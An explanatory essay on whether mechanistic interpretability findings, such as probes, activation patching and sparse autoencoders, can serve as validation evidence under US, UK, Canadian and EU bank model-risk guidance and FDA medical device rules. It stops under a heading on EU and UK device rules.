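# Can mechanistic interpretability evidence meet model risk management requirements in finance and healthcare?

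## What do model validation and mechanistic interpretability each do?

Model risk management is how an institution limits the harm its models can cause. A bank keeps an inventory of its models, tests them, has independent people review them, monitors them in use and makes named staff accountable for them. Medical device makers follow different rules with much the same purpose. Mechanistic interpretability is a newer field of AI research that studies how a neural network's internal computations produce its outputs. Banks and device makers now use neural networks that no reviewer can check by reading them, which raises the question of whether an institution that has to show its model is sound could use findings about the network's internals as evidence.

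### Models and the people who check them

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US agencies issued in April 2026, defines a bank's model as a method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), replaced the earlier guidance, SR 11-7. One model might estimate the chance that a borrower will default, and another might flag suspicious card payments. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules with no theory behind them. For a medical device maker, a model is all or part of a product sold for a stated use in a stated group of patients, such as software that outlines tumors on scans.

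A model can be wrong because its developers trained it on borrowers who no longer resemble the people applying, or because it learned a shortcut. For example, hospitals tend to use portable scanners for patients too ill to leave their beds. If those scanners print a label on each chest X-ray, a network trained to detect pneumonia can score well by detecting the label. A good model can also cause harm when it is misused, as when a lender applies a mortgage model to small businesses or a clinic uses a tool for adults on children. The Federal Reserve counts only adverse financial consequences as model risk. Extended to medicine, model risk is the possibility of harm from a model that is wrong or misused.

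In banking, validation is a review of whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie, and it normally comes before first use. The validator examines conceptual soundness, which is whether the design, assumptions and data suit the model's purpose. In outcomes analysis, the validator compares the model's outputs with what later happened, for example by checking whether about 2% of the borrowers given a 2% chance of default did default. Monitoring then continues for as long as the bank uses the model. Supervisors also look for effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the expertise to find a fault, the independence to report it and the standing to get the model changed.

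For medical devices, "validation" instead means evidence that the device meets its users' needs and its intended use, and it often includes a study on patients from hospitals that contributed no training data. Outside reviewers also play a larger part than in banking, where validators are mostly the bank's own employees or contractors. Many devices cannot be sold until a regulator or a certification body has examined the maker's evidence.

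### Inside a neural network

A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by quantities called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function (commonly one that sets negative values to zero) and passes the new numbers on. During training, an algorithm runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. The trained network then uses the same weights for every input. The numbers it computes for a particular input, such as an X-ray or a sentence, are called activations, and they change with each input.

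Most language models use a design called the transformer. For each word or fragment of a word, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Each layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. This running total is called the residual stream. Because every layer reads from and writes to it, researchers often take measurements and make changes there.

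These numbers have no labels. A validator who printed out the activations would learn almost nothing, because each position in the list usually helps represent many unrelated things, and a single concept is usually spread over many positions. Researchers have developed several methods for dealing with this.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations, such as whether an X-ray came from a portable scanner. If the probe works, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers use causal interventions, in which they change some activations or components and see whether the output changes.

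Activation patching and steering are both causal interventions. Activation patching copies activations from the network's run on one input into its run on another. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the researcher runs the network on an intact prompt and a corrupted one, puts a single component's activations from the intact run into the corrupted run, and measures how much of the original behavior returns. Steering adds a chosen direction, in effect a fixed list of numbers, to the activations to push the output a certain way.

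A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activations as a few active "features" drawn from a very large set, in the hope that a person can name each feature. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is, in Lan and colleagues' definition, "hypothesized to implement a specific behavior", so a validator should treat its role in that behavior as a hypothesis.

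### Three things that people call an explanation

In 2025, supervisors at the European Central Bank (ECB) questioned 13 of the euro area's largest banks about AI and found no shared understanding of what explainability means in practice. This is partly because the word covers at least three different things.

Some models are simple enough to understand by reading them. A credit scorecard might give an applicant 30 points for ten years in the same job and subtract 45 for a missed payment, and the lender decides based on the total. Anyone with the scorecard can redo the calculation by hand, so no separate explanation is necessary. The same is true of a decision tree with a dozen branches.

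A post-hoc explanation accounts for a model's output after the fact, often by fitting a simpler model or scoring the inputs. LIME makes many slight changes to the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula that approximates the model near that one case. SHAP takes the difference between one applicant's score and the average score and divides it among inputs such as income and a missed payment, using a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. In their general form, both tools need only inputs and outputs, so they work on almost any model but cannot distinguish between two models that produce the same outputs in different ways. Banks rely heavily on this kind of explanation. In the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), most of the sampled banks said they could explain in detail how their systems reach decisions, and the methods they named included explainability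 tools and measures of how much each input variable contributes.

An account of the network's internals is a claim about the steps between the image and the pneumonia score. For example, the claim might be that certain components detect the scanner's label and their output raises the score. Such an account can distinguish between two networks that agree on every test image when one relies on the lungs and the other on the label. The account can also be wrong, and the network's outputs alone will not always reveal the error.

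The reasons a language model writes for its own answer are further output from the same network, although they can look like an account of its internals. Obtaining them doesn't require examining the model's activations. This distinction is easily lost in research on lending. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (Golec and AlabdulJalil, 2025) reviews 60 papers and includes step-by-step prompting and the model's plain-language justifications in its survey of interpretability.

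An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches the computation that produced the output. Faithfulness matters most when someone is owed the truth about a decision. For example, a US lender that refuses an applicant must send an adverse action notice stating the specific reasons, and a plausible reason that played no part in the refusal does not meet that duty. Explanations are called explanation theater when an institution produces them to satisfy a reviewer and they do not reveal how the model works or how well it works. Any of these kinds of explanation can be theater, including an account of the model's internals.

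### Which models the question concerns

Mechanistic interpretability methods such as probes and patching require a neural network and access to its weights, or at least enough access to record and change its activations. These requirements exclude a large share of the models that banks now validate.

Much credit scoring uses logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability, or gradient boosting, which builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. A boosted model can be as hard to interpret as a neural network, but it has no layers of activations to probe. The best recent evidence on what banks use comes from the ECB's workshops. No participating bank used generative AI for credit scoring; the banks cited development time, cost and trustworthiness, and kept to established machine learning. *AI's impact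 on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), which summarizes the same workshops, reports that models based on decision trees dominate both credit scoring and fraud detection, and that neural networks appear mainly in fraud detection.

Singh and colleagues warn against generalizing from the 13 banks, which described their own systems and which supervisors had picked because they already used AI. Still, ten of the 13 used AI for credit scoring, and by the ECB's count those ten were about 67% of all the large banks that reported having such a system in production. The ten banks in the sample that used AI for fraud detection were only 26% of the large banks that reported having a system for that purpose.

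Fraud detection is therefore the traditional banking task where a neural network is most likely to make the decision. Most banks in the sample had also built their own fraud models, so their validators could access the weights. Mechanistic interpretability methods should in principle work on these networks, though most of the research concerns language models and image networks.

Language models have spread quickly through the rest of the bank. In September 2025 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common rules for EU banks, reported in *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) that 92% of EU banks were deploying some form of AI. It also reported that 55% of surveyed banks used general-purpose or agentic AI (systems that plan and carry out tasks) in processes that touch consumers. Its list of the most common uses includes detecting fraud and notifying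 customers of it, which seems to conflict with the ECB's finding that no bank in its workshops had adopted generative AI for fraud detection. The two bodies asked different banks, and one may count a system that words fraud alerts as fraud detection while the other does not.

Surveys of firms may also overstate how central language models are to decisions. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 352 firms worldwide and found that 61% of financial technology firms and 58% of traditional institutions used foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that include today's language models. It also found that 54% of respondents were piloting or running some kind of AI in credit risk and underwriting, compared with 73% in customer support. The published figures do not show how many of the credit systems contain a foundation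 model. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) counted applications instead of firms and found that foundation models made up 17% of all AI uses.

Some of the research that Golec and AlabdulJalil review uses mixed systems, in which a language model extracts risk indicators from text and a boosted-tree model combines them with the usual financial data to make the final estimate. A validator could probe the language model but would still need other tools for the boosted-tree model.

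Mechanistic interpretability also requires access to a model's internals, which validators often lack. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's. These companies don't release the weights of their leading models, so a bank that sends them text and gets text back has no activations to study. Only 20% used Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download, and 15% used models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which also publishes its weights. Even these figures overstate what validators can examine, since a firm can use an open model through a hosting company without having access to the weights. The vendor could run the analysis and share the results, but the validator would then be relying on the vendor's account of its own product.

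Medical devices are a better match for mechanistic interpretability. Many AI devices read images, largely with neural networks, and the manufacturer usually holds the weights of what it sells. The match is poor in US banking also because the Federal Reserve's guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, the subject of most recent interpretability research.

### Three standards of evidence

Whether a finding is good enough depends on how it will be used. The chest X-ray network can illustrate three uses, each more demanding than the last.

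The least demanding use of interpretability evidence is to inform a review. For example, a probe might show that the scanner type can be read from a network's activations. That gives the validator a reason to cover the corner of every test image and rerun the test, even without believing that the network relies on the scanner type. If the probe was misleading, the bank or manufacturer has lost a day's work.

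A finding must meet a higher standard when the validation file cites it as evidence for a specific claim, such as "On 5,000 test images from four hospitals, removing the scanner information from the activations changed the diagnosis in fewer than one case in 200." The claim specifies the data, the intervention and the size of the effect, so a second validator can repeat the work and may find it false. The evidence also needs controls. Lan and colleagues recommend, among other checks, running the same method on a random model or on scrambled labels to confirm the result disappears, and reporting the cases where the method failed.

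Certifying that a requirement is met is a different task, because the requirement also covers patients nobody tested and faults nobody looked for. It might be that the device is safe and effective for its intended patients, or that the reasons in a refusal letter are the ones that led to the refusal. Our imaginary validator has dealt with the scanner label but knows nothing yet about any other shortcut the model may use. Someone must also sign the conclusion and be accountable for it. Lan and colleagues argue that safety-critical fields such as medical AI make little use of interpretability findings because "stakeholders cannot certify their validity". They are describing an earlier step, checking that the finding itself is correct, and a correct finding could still fall well short of showing that the requirement is met.

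Almost no single piece of evidence meets this last standard. The Federal Reserve accepts that material model risk can remain after rigorous validation, and even after a good result on 5,000 patients, a model's performance on the next one is still an inference. Institutions and regulators base their decisions on many pieces of evidence, so the fair comparison for an interpretability finding is with the other evidence they review.

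## What do bank supervisors expect of model validation?

US banks spent fifteen years validating their models under guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. Validators took much of their vocabulary from it, including effective challenge, conceptual soundness and outcomes analysis. According to the law firm Davis Polk, many people found it overly prescriptive yet unclear in key areas. On April 17, 2026, the three agencies withdrew and replaced it, along with a 2021 statement on the models that banks use to detect money laundering. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, also rescinded the OCC's handbook on the subject and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

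The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the same replacement text, the Fed as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. Its definition of a model is narrower than the old one, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out, so banks may be able to drop some simple tools from their inventories.

### How much scrutiny a model gets

The agencies want banks to scrutinize a model in proportion to the risk it poses. Part of that risk, which they call inherent risk, rises with the model's complexity, the number of assumptions behind it and the problems in its data. A neural network therefore usually has more inherent risk than a scorecard. The agencies also consider the model's materiality, which depends on its exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's business decisions rely on the model's output. As for purpose, a model that helps a bank meet a regulatory requirement or manage its financial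 risk generally counts as riskier than one that does neither.

Suppose a bank uses one neural network to score every card payment for fraud and another to choose which customers get a marketing email. The networks may be equally complex, but only the fraud network is likely to be material. For the email network, the bank might do little more than identify it as immaterial and watch for changes that would make it material. Mechanistic interpretability takes skilled labor, so a bank trying it would sensibly start with the fraud network.

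Banks should also consider their models in aggregate, because models that share data, assumptions or methods can fail at the same time. If a bank trained its neural networks for detecting fraud and money laundering on the same flawed records, a validator who found a fault inside one would have good reason to examine the other.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank if its models are numerous and complex, or if its activities go beyond traditional community banking. An example might be a $5 billion bank that lends nationwide through an app and uses machine learning to approve the loans. The OCC had already relaxed its position on ordinary community banks in 2025, when it clarified that they did not have to validate their models every year.

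### What goes into a validation

To assess conceptual soundness, a validator also reviews the tests that the developers ran while building the model. These may include running the model on data held back from training and on data from a different period. The validator then has to judge whether the developers' evidence is good enough and whether there is enough of it.

Outcomes analysis can include back-testing the model's past predictions or examining the cases where it was badly wrong. If errors persistently exceed the bank's thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. Outcomes analysis usually gives the most direct evidence of whether a model works, but in lending, a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and a mortgage borrower may take years to default. Evidence about how a model arrives at its scores could help, since a validator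 can collect it without waiting for an outcome.

Monitoring covers changes in the bank's products, customers, data and markets that could make a once-accurate model unreliable. A bank that finds such a problem can rebuild the model or apply an overlay, which is an adjustment to the model's output. The agencies also allow a bank to use a model before validation is complete if the need is urgent, provided the bank pays more attention to the model's limitations, for instance by restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

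Effective challenge applies at every stage, from development to monitoring. The agencies care more about the rigor of the review than about the reviewers' place in the organization. If the only people at the bank who understand a mechanistic experiment, such as activation patching, are the developers who ran it, nobody can challenge the result. The bank could hire outside specialists, but the agencies would want it to oversee their work, which also takes some expertise. Internal audit is unlikely to solve the problem, because it usually checks that the validation process works without repeating the validation.

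The agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its model's code, data or methodology, but they still want the bank to understand the model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance. The bank can test the model on its own customers, compare the outputs with later outcomes and document any changes it makes to fit the model to its business, all without access to the weights. Because the agencies accept that banks will use models they cannot fully inspect, they in effect accept that a model can pass validation without mechanistic evidence.

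### Interpretability as evidence of conceptual soundness

In the Federal Reserve's text of the guidance, the word "interpretability" appears only in the paragraph on conceptual soundness. The agencies write there that evaluating a model's theoretical construction may be important for some models, but that for others it may be more practical to use different assessments, "such as interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". They do not define interpretability or mention explainability.

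The passage makes sense because a theory gives a validator something to check. A standard formula for pricing a stock option follows from stated assumptions about how share prices move, so the validator can rework the derivation and ask whether the assumptions are reasonable for the bank's products. A neural network that scores card payments has no such derivation. Its developers chose the data, the number of layers and the training procedure, and the training algorithm then set the weights to whatever values reduced the error. A validator can review the developers' choices and still not know why the network gives a high score to a $40 payment at a gas station.

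In benchmarking, the validator runs a second model on the same payments and investigates cases where the two disagree. Agreement is somewhat reassuring, but two models trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

An interpretability measure would address why the model gave a particular score. The validator might suspect that the fraud network raises the score of every payment to a foreign merchant, even when the customer is clearly on vacation. SHAP, which divides a score among the inputs, would show how much the merchant's country contributed. A causal intervention might also show whether the network combines the country with the customer's other recent payments before raising the score. Both would seem to qualify as interpretability measures in the ordinary sense.

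The agencies probably had tools like SHAP in mind, since banks already use them. Those tools take little effort to run, so a validator would need a reason to do mechanistic work as well. The best reason is that tools like SHAP cannot distinguish between the possible explanations of how the network works, and relying on a wrong one could cause serious harm.

The agencies also permit interpretability measures without requiring them. They write only that such measures "may be more practical" for some models, so a bank that never uses one has not departed from the guidance. The agencies do not offer these measures as a substitute for outcomes analysis or monitoring. A bank that could convincingly explain how its fraud-detection network works internally, but had no record of how much fraud it caught, would have a poor validation file.

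### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

In a footnote to the definition of a model, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance, describing them as "novel and rapidly evolving". They add that the principles apply to other AI models, and that a bank's own risk management practices should determine the controls for anything the guidance does not cover.

The fraud network is therefore in scope, but a customer service chatbot is not. So the passage on interpretability measures applies mainly to kinds of network that mechanistic researchers have studied relatively little. A bank can still study a language model's internals, but it cannot cite the conceptual soundness paragraph to argue that the results should count as validation evidence.

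Some systems are hard to classify because the agencies do not define "generative". For example, a bank could take an open-weight language model, remove the part that produces words and train the rest to estimate the probability of default from a loan officer's notes. The resulting classifier is probably in scope, since it turns input data into a quantitative estimate and no longer generates anything. If so, it would be one of the more promising cases for mechanistic evidence in US banking, because many of the methods that researchers developed on language models should also work on it.

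When a language model supplies inputs to a boosted-tree model, the tree model is in scope but the language model apparently is not. However, the agencies count the quality of a model's inputs as part of its inherent risk. The tree model's validator therefore has good reason to check what the language model extracted against the original text, even if no one validates the language model itself.

An opinion piece in American Banker supports the exclusion, arguing that rigidly applying the old framework to language models was slowing careful deployment, but criticizes the agencies for offering no replacement. That criticism was fair in April, when the agencies had only a plan to ask for public comment, but the OCC has since published a partial answer.

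### What remains if the guidance is not enforceable

The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", so an examiner cannot fault a bank merely for departing from the text, for example by skipping outcomes analysis. The agencies reserve the right to act over violations of law, and over unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model risk management. In US banking law, "unsafe or unsound" roughly means imprudent conduct that could cause a bank serious losses.

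A bank that built up a large loan portfolio using an untested model could still face supervisory action, because lending that way is reckless. A lender that failed to give refused applicants the specific reasons for the refusal would be breaking the law, even if it had documented its model validation thoroughly.

It is debatable how much the change of tone matters. The American Banker piece notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The piece infers that supervisors fully expected banks to follow SR 11-7 whatever its label, and warns that the new guidance has the same structure. The legal argument is weak, because the Act, which requires agencies to send their rules to Congress, defines a rule broadly enough to include non-binding guidance. The 2026 text also disclaims consequences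 more explicitly than most guidance does. The practical argument is stronger, because banks will still have to answer examiners' questions about how they test and monitor their AI.

Banks don't need permission to include mechanistic evidence, such as a probe result or a patching experiment, in a validation file. But examiners don't have to accept it as proof of anything, and neither banks nor examiners have a published standard for judging its quality.

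### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

On November 4, 2026, the OCC published a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI, which it now calls "super intelligence", a term from a recent executive order. In the framework, the OCC says the term covers the technologies previously called AI, together with their promise and advancing capabilities. Despite the name, the bulletin introducing the framework, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026; Bulletin 2026-54), concerns ordinary business uses. The OCC lists uses including credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. Because the April guidance already covers other AI models, the OCC describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems.

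The OCC's framework is for examiners and sets no expectations for banks. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. If a language model approves bad loans, the bank should manage the problem as credit risk.

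The OCC's overarching principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure or misuse grow. A bank may classify a use of AI by those consequences, how much agency the AI has and how much human oversight it gets, rather than by technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write internal drafts.

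This is sensible, but it weakens the case for requiring mechanistic evidence. The April guidance treats complexity by itself as raising a model's inherent risk, which gives a bank some reason to try to understand a complicated network. Under the examiner framework, a bank could lower the risk of an opaque model by restricting what the model may do, or by having an employee approve each action, without learning more about how it works. For many uses, these controls will be cheaper and more reliable than interpretability research.

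Explainability has a modest role in the framework. It is one of nine factors that a bank could consider when classifying a use of AI, according to Morrison Foerster's client briefing *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Others include whether a decision is reversible, how sensitive the data are and how autonomously the system acts. The OCC also recognizes that complexity and opacity may make it harder for a bank to explain an outcome or detect that it has broken a rule, but they don't change the bank's legal obligations.

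The OCC says certain existing model risk management principles "may be instructive" for developing, validating and monitoring these systems. Banks may adjust the scope, frequency and independence of the work according to the stakes and the technology's particular features, including non-determinism and continuous updates. A language model's output is usually partly random, so it can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, and a single successful test is weak evidence. Updates are a particular problem for mechanistic evidence because a finding about a circuit describes one set of weights. If the vendor replaces the model, the validator has to repeat the experiment or stop relying on the finding.

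The entry on testing is similarly flexible: the range, rigor, frequency and independence of the tests depend on how material the use is. The OCC's view of monitoring may be more useful to someone making the case for interpretability, because the OCC suggests that banks look at rare events that could cause material harm as well as at average performance. A failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations will probably not show up in a test of 5,000. If a validator could identify the internal conditions that produce the failure, the bank might be able to look for them directly. This is an argument for doing interpretability research, but the OCC has not asked anyone to do it.

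The framework is not binding, but Morrison Foerster advises that it still offers insight into what examiners may consider, so it is worth reading before an examination. Its emphasis is more on consequences, oversight, testing and resilience than on how a network computes its answer.

### Other countries' rules

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, does not exclude generative AI from its principles for managing model risk. *SS1/23* (2023), which took effect on May 17, 2024, applies these principles to every type of model that informs a bank's business decisions, whether built or bought and "regardless of technology". However, *PS6/23* (2023), the PRA's response to the consultation, limits the principles to firms with permission to use internal models to calculate regulatory capital, the financial cushion that a bank must keep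 against losses.

In the UK, interpretability matters at an earlier stage than in the US guidance, when banks sort their models into tiers based partly on complexity. The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* allows the complexity assessment to include measures of a model's interpretability, explainability and transparency where necessary, especially for new techniques. A network that nobody can interpret may therefore be rated as more complex and receive more scrutiny. A bank might then argue that the rating should fall because mechanistic research has made its network easier to interpret. A validator should be wary of this, since researchers may have explained one behavior of the network and know nothing about the rest.

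The PRA amended the statement on April 23, 2026, to clarify that a firm does not have to meet the statement's expectations to get permission to use an internal model. Under the PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026), a firm that receives permission for the first time has 12 months to comply.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published the final version of *Guideline E-23* on September 11, 2025, according to the law firm Blakes. The guideline will take effect on May 1, 2027, and will apply to insurers and trust companies as well as banks. Institutions had asked for more guidance on explainability, and OSFI replied in its covering letter that it had added some throughout the model lifecycle. Canadian institutions will therefore have to consider explainability when they design and monitor a model, as well as when they validate it. How much they have to do will depend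 on their size, complexity and risk, because OSFI applies the guideline proportionately.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. The draft covers generative AI and AI agents, and includes transparency and explainability among the controls financial institutions should apply in proportion to risk.

The ECB's expectations are the firmest, although they apply to a narrow group of models. The July 2025 revision of its guide to internal models added a section on machine learning in the models that banks use to calculate their capital. The ECB expects these models to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. Euro area banks need supervisory permission to use them, so a large bank that cannot explain a model may be unable to use it to calculate its capital. The safest way to meet these expectations is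 often to choose a simpler model, which leaves the bank with no neural network for mechanistic methods to explain.

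## What do medical device rules and the EU AI Act require?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must clear many medical devices before their makers can sell them, and it decides mainly on how well a device performs for a stated use. European device law has a similar emphasis. The EU's AI Act will also require device makers and some lenders to help users interpret a system's output.

### How a device reaches the US market

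The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices so far have been in Class II, for moderate risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Their makers generally use the 510(k) route, which requires them to show that their product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, based on intended use, technology and test performance.

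If a low- or moderate-risk device is too novel for such a comparison, the maker can file a De Novo request. The maker has to show that general rules and any special conditions the FDA sets, such as particular tests or warnings, would keep the device reasonably safe and effective. A high-risk (Class III) device needs premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

Suppose a company wants to sell the chest X-ray network that detects pneumonia. Under 510(k), it would look for cleared software with the same purpose and report how many pneumonia cases its network finds and how many healthy patients it wrongly flags. That software could be a non-AI product, since the FDA accepts that an AI device can be equivalent to one with the same intended use if, among other conditions, the AI device doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Two products that work very differently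 inside can therefore count as equivalent, so the company can get clearance without explaining how its network reaches an answer. The other two routes require more evidence, but it is also about safety and performance.

The FDA has authorized about 1,450 AI devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports that the agency rejected a petition to exempt some radiology detection programs from 510(k) review, so those programs will still have to go through it.

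### What the FDA asks about the model

The FDA's most detailed text on AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft. It was issued in January 2025 and covers what makers should submit and how they should manage the device afterward. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists the final version as a second-tier priority, but the agency did not finish it. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it is now a top priority for fiscal 2027. Even the final version will not be binding, because makers may satisfy the law in another way.

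For validation, the FDA wants makers to keep test data separate from development data and, in general, to collect it at different sites. It suggests that at least three sites in different parts of the US may be appropriate. It also wants results broken down by patient characteristics, by site and by the equipment that collected the data.

That last breakdown could expose the X-ray network's shortcut. If the network relies on the label that portable scanners print, it will probably miss pneumonia in patients scanned on fixed machines, and a table of results by scanner type would show this without the maker having to examine any activations. Mechanistic evidence is more useful when nobody has thought of the right subgroup or there are too few patients in it.

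The FDA does ask the maker to describe the model's architecture, inputs, outputs, features and parameters, and the measure of error that training reduced, in enough detail for "a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model". This is more than banks usually get from their vendors, but it describes how the developers built the network. Another engineer could follow the description and produce a second network that also relies on the scanner's label, without either company knowing.

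The agency recognizes that many models are opaque and may rely on correlations with no plausible biological mechanism. Its remedies mostly concern the information users receive. Makers should treat missing or confusing information as a risk to manage, and the labeling should explain what the output means, how well the device performs in important subgroups, and its known limitations. If the device displays a heatmap over the scan, the labeling should also explain the heatmap.

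The law firm DLA Piper (2025) concludes from the FDA's draft that transparency and explainability are important in showing that a device is safe and effective, and that people other than end users should be able to understand the device's logic. This is a reasonable account of the agency's aims, but a manufacturer could produce the documents the FDA lists without running any experiment on the network's internals.

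A maker that has run such experiments could still use them in its submission. If a causal intervention showed that the network was responding to the scanner's label, the maker could record the risk, describe its response and disclose any remaining limitation. The FDA encourages makers that use novel validation methods to consult it early, through a program that gives feedback before a formal application. A company hoping to rely on a mechanistic result should probably use that program, because the agency has no published standard for judging one.

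### Updating a device after clearance

A device maker that retrains its network may need a new submission to the FDA. It can instead include a predetermined change control plan in its original application, describing the changes it expects to make and how it will assess them. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without another submission. Congress wrote this arrangement into law in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in August 2025. The guidance also covers labeling and the changes that still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

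A mechanistic finding may not hold after retraining, so a maker that relied on one would do well to include the experiment in its plan. For example, it could commit to removing the scanner information from each retrained network's activations and withholding the update if more than one diagnosis in 200 changed. The FDA does not ask for this kind of test, but it would fit the plan's purpose, which is to set the tests before anyone sees the results.

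### Can a clinician review the basis of a recommendation?

US device law comes closest to requiring an explanation in its definition of a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded from that definition some clinical decision support software, which gives doctors information or recommendations about a patient. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) explains that the software must meet four criteria to be excluded. It must not analyze medical images, signals or patterns, it must display or analyze medical information, and it must support or advise a health professional. The professional must also be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

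If a program recommends a lower dose of a drug and displays the patient's kidney function and the guideline it applied, a doctor can check the reasoning in a minute. If a neural network produced the same advice from the patient's whole record but displayed only the dose, the doctor would have no reasoning to check.

The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria in January 2026. According to McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins*, the new version departs from the 2022 one and lets more products reach the market without premarket review. But a tool that suggests a diagnosis still cannot analyze the underlying image or rely on information from outside "well-understood and accepted sources", according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

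Mechanistic evidence is unlikely to help software pass this test. A doctor can't check a patching experiment during an appointment the way they can look up a guideline, and a finding about how the network usually behaves is not the basis for a recommendation about one patient. The first criterion also rules out image networks, which are the most promising medical models for this research. A company that wants to avoid device regulation has more reason to use simple rules and cite its sources than to produce mechanistic evidence.

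### Shared principles and generative AI

In 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published principles for good machine learning practice. Several concern data. For example, patients in the data should represent the intended population, and the training and test sets should be independent. Another principle mentions interpretability, and Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, summarize it as a focus on the performance of the "Human-AI team" and on human interpretability. Under this principle, clinicians should be able to understand the output well enough to make good decisions with it. A maker could test that by comparing radiologists' accuracy with and without the network.

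The same three regulators later published transparency principles, which say that makers should communicate a device's intended use, development and performance, and the model's logic when available. So a maker that cannot explain its network's logic can still follow the principles.

The FDA has no settled approach to generative AI. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The agency had published a discussion paper on August 18 and invited comments on risk, premarket evaluation and monitoring (FDA, 2026). Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that one idea in the paper is a "competency-based approach", similar to how doctors are evaluated.

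Medical boards license doctors based on their training, exams and supervised practice, without needing to know what happens in their brains during a diagnosis. If the FDA evaluated language models the same way, it would have even less reason to ask about their internals. The analogy is imperfect because examiners know roughly how doctors fail, while a language model that passes the same exam may fail in ways no doctor would. Evidence about the model's internals could help find those failures.

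The FDA may never adopt the proposal. The agency stresses that its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is not guidance, even in draft, and does not set expectations for the evidence in future submissions. Draft guidance on generative AI is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027.

### What makers disclose about explainability

The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for many of the devices it authorizes. Salih and colleagues collected 1,105 of these summaries for AI devices from 2021 to 2025 and looked for evidence on six principles of trustworthy AI: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. They searched for keywords, checked the context by hand and kept 519 summaries for analysis. Of those, 24.7% had no evidence for any principle, and none had evidence for all six.

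Evidence of explainability was the rarest, at 3.5% of devices (18). That share never exceeded 5.5% in any year and was zero in 2023. Evidence of robustness was the most common, at 57.6%, and 33.5% of devices had evidence of universality, such as testing at several institutions.

A summary could meet the criterion for explainability just by mentioning a saliency map, which colors the parts of an image that most affected the output, or by describing highlighted regions. A radiologist may find the highlighting useful, but a bright patch over the lung does not show what the network computed from that area.

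The percentages also overstate how much evidence the summaries contain, because Salih and colleagues excluded 586 summaries for lacking relevant evidence. Including them lowers the share with evidence of explainability to about 1.6% and raises the share with no evidence for any principle to about 65%.

However, the public summaries are much shorter than the full submissions, which are confidential. Any mechanistic analysis would be in the full submission, along with the detailed model description that the FDA recommends. Salih and colleagues caution that missing evidence does not prove that a maker failed to comply. Their study is good evidence that hospitals and patients can learn little from the summaries about how these devices work, but weaker evidence about what the FDA's reviewers see. Still, makers have little reason to submit an analysis that the agency does not request.

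### Device rules in the EU and the UK

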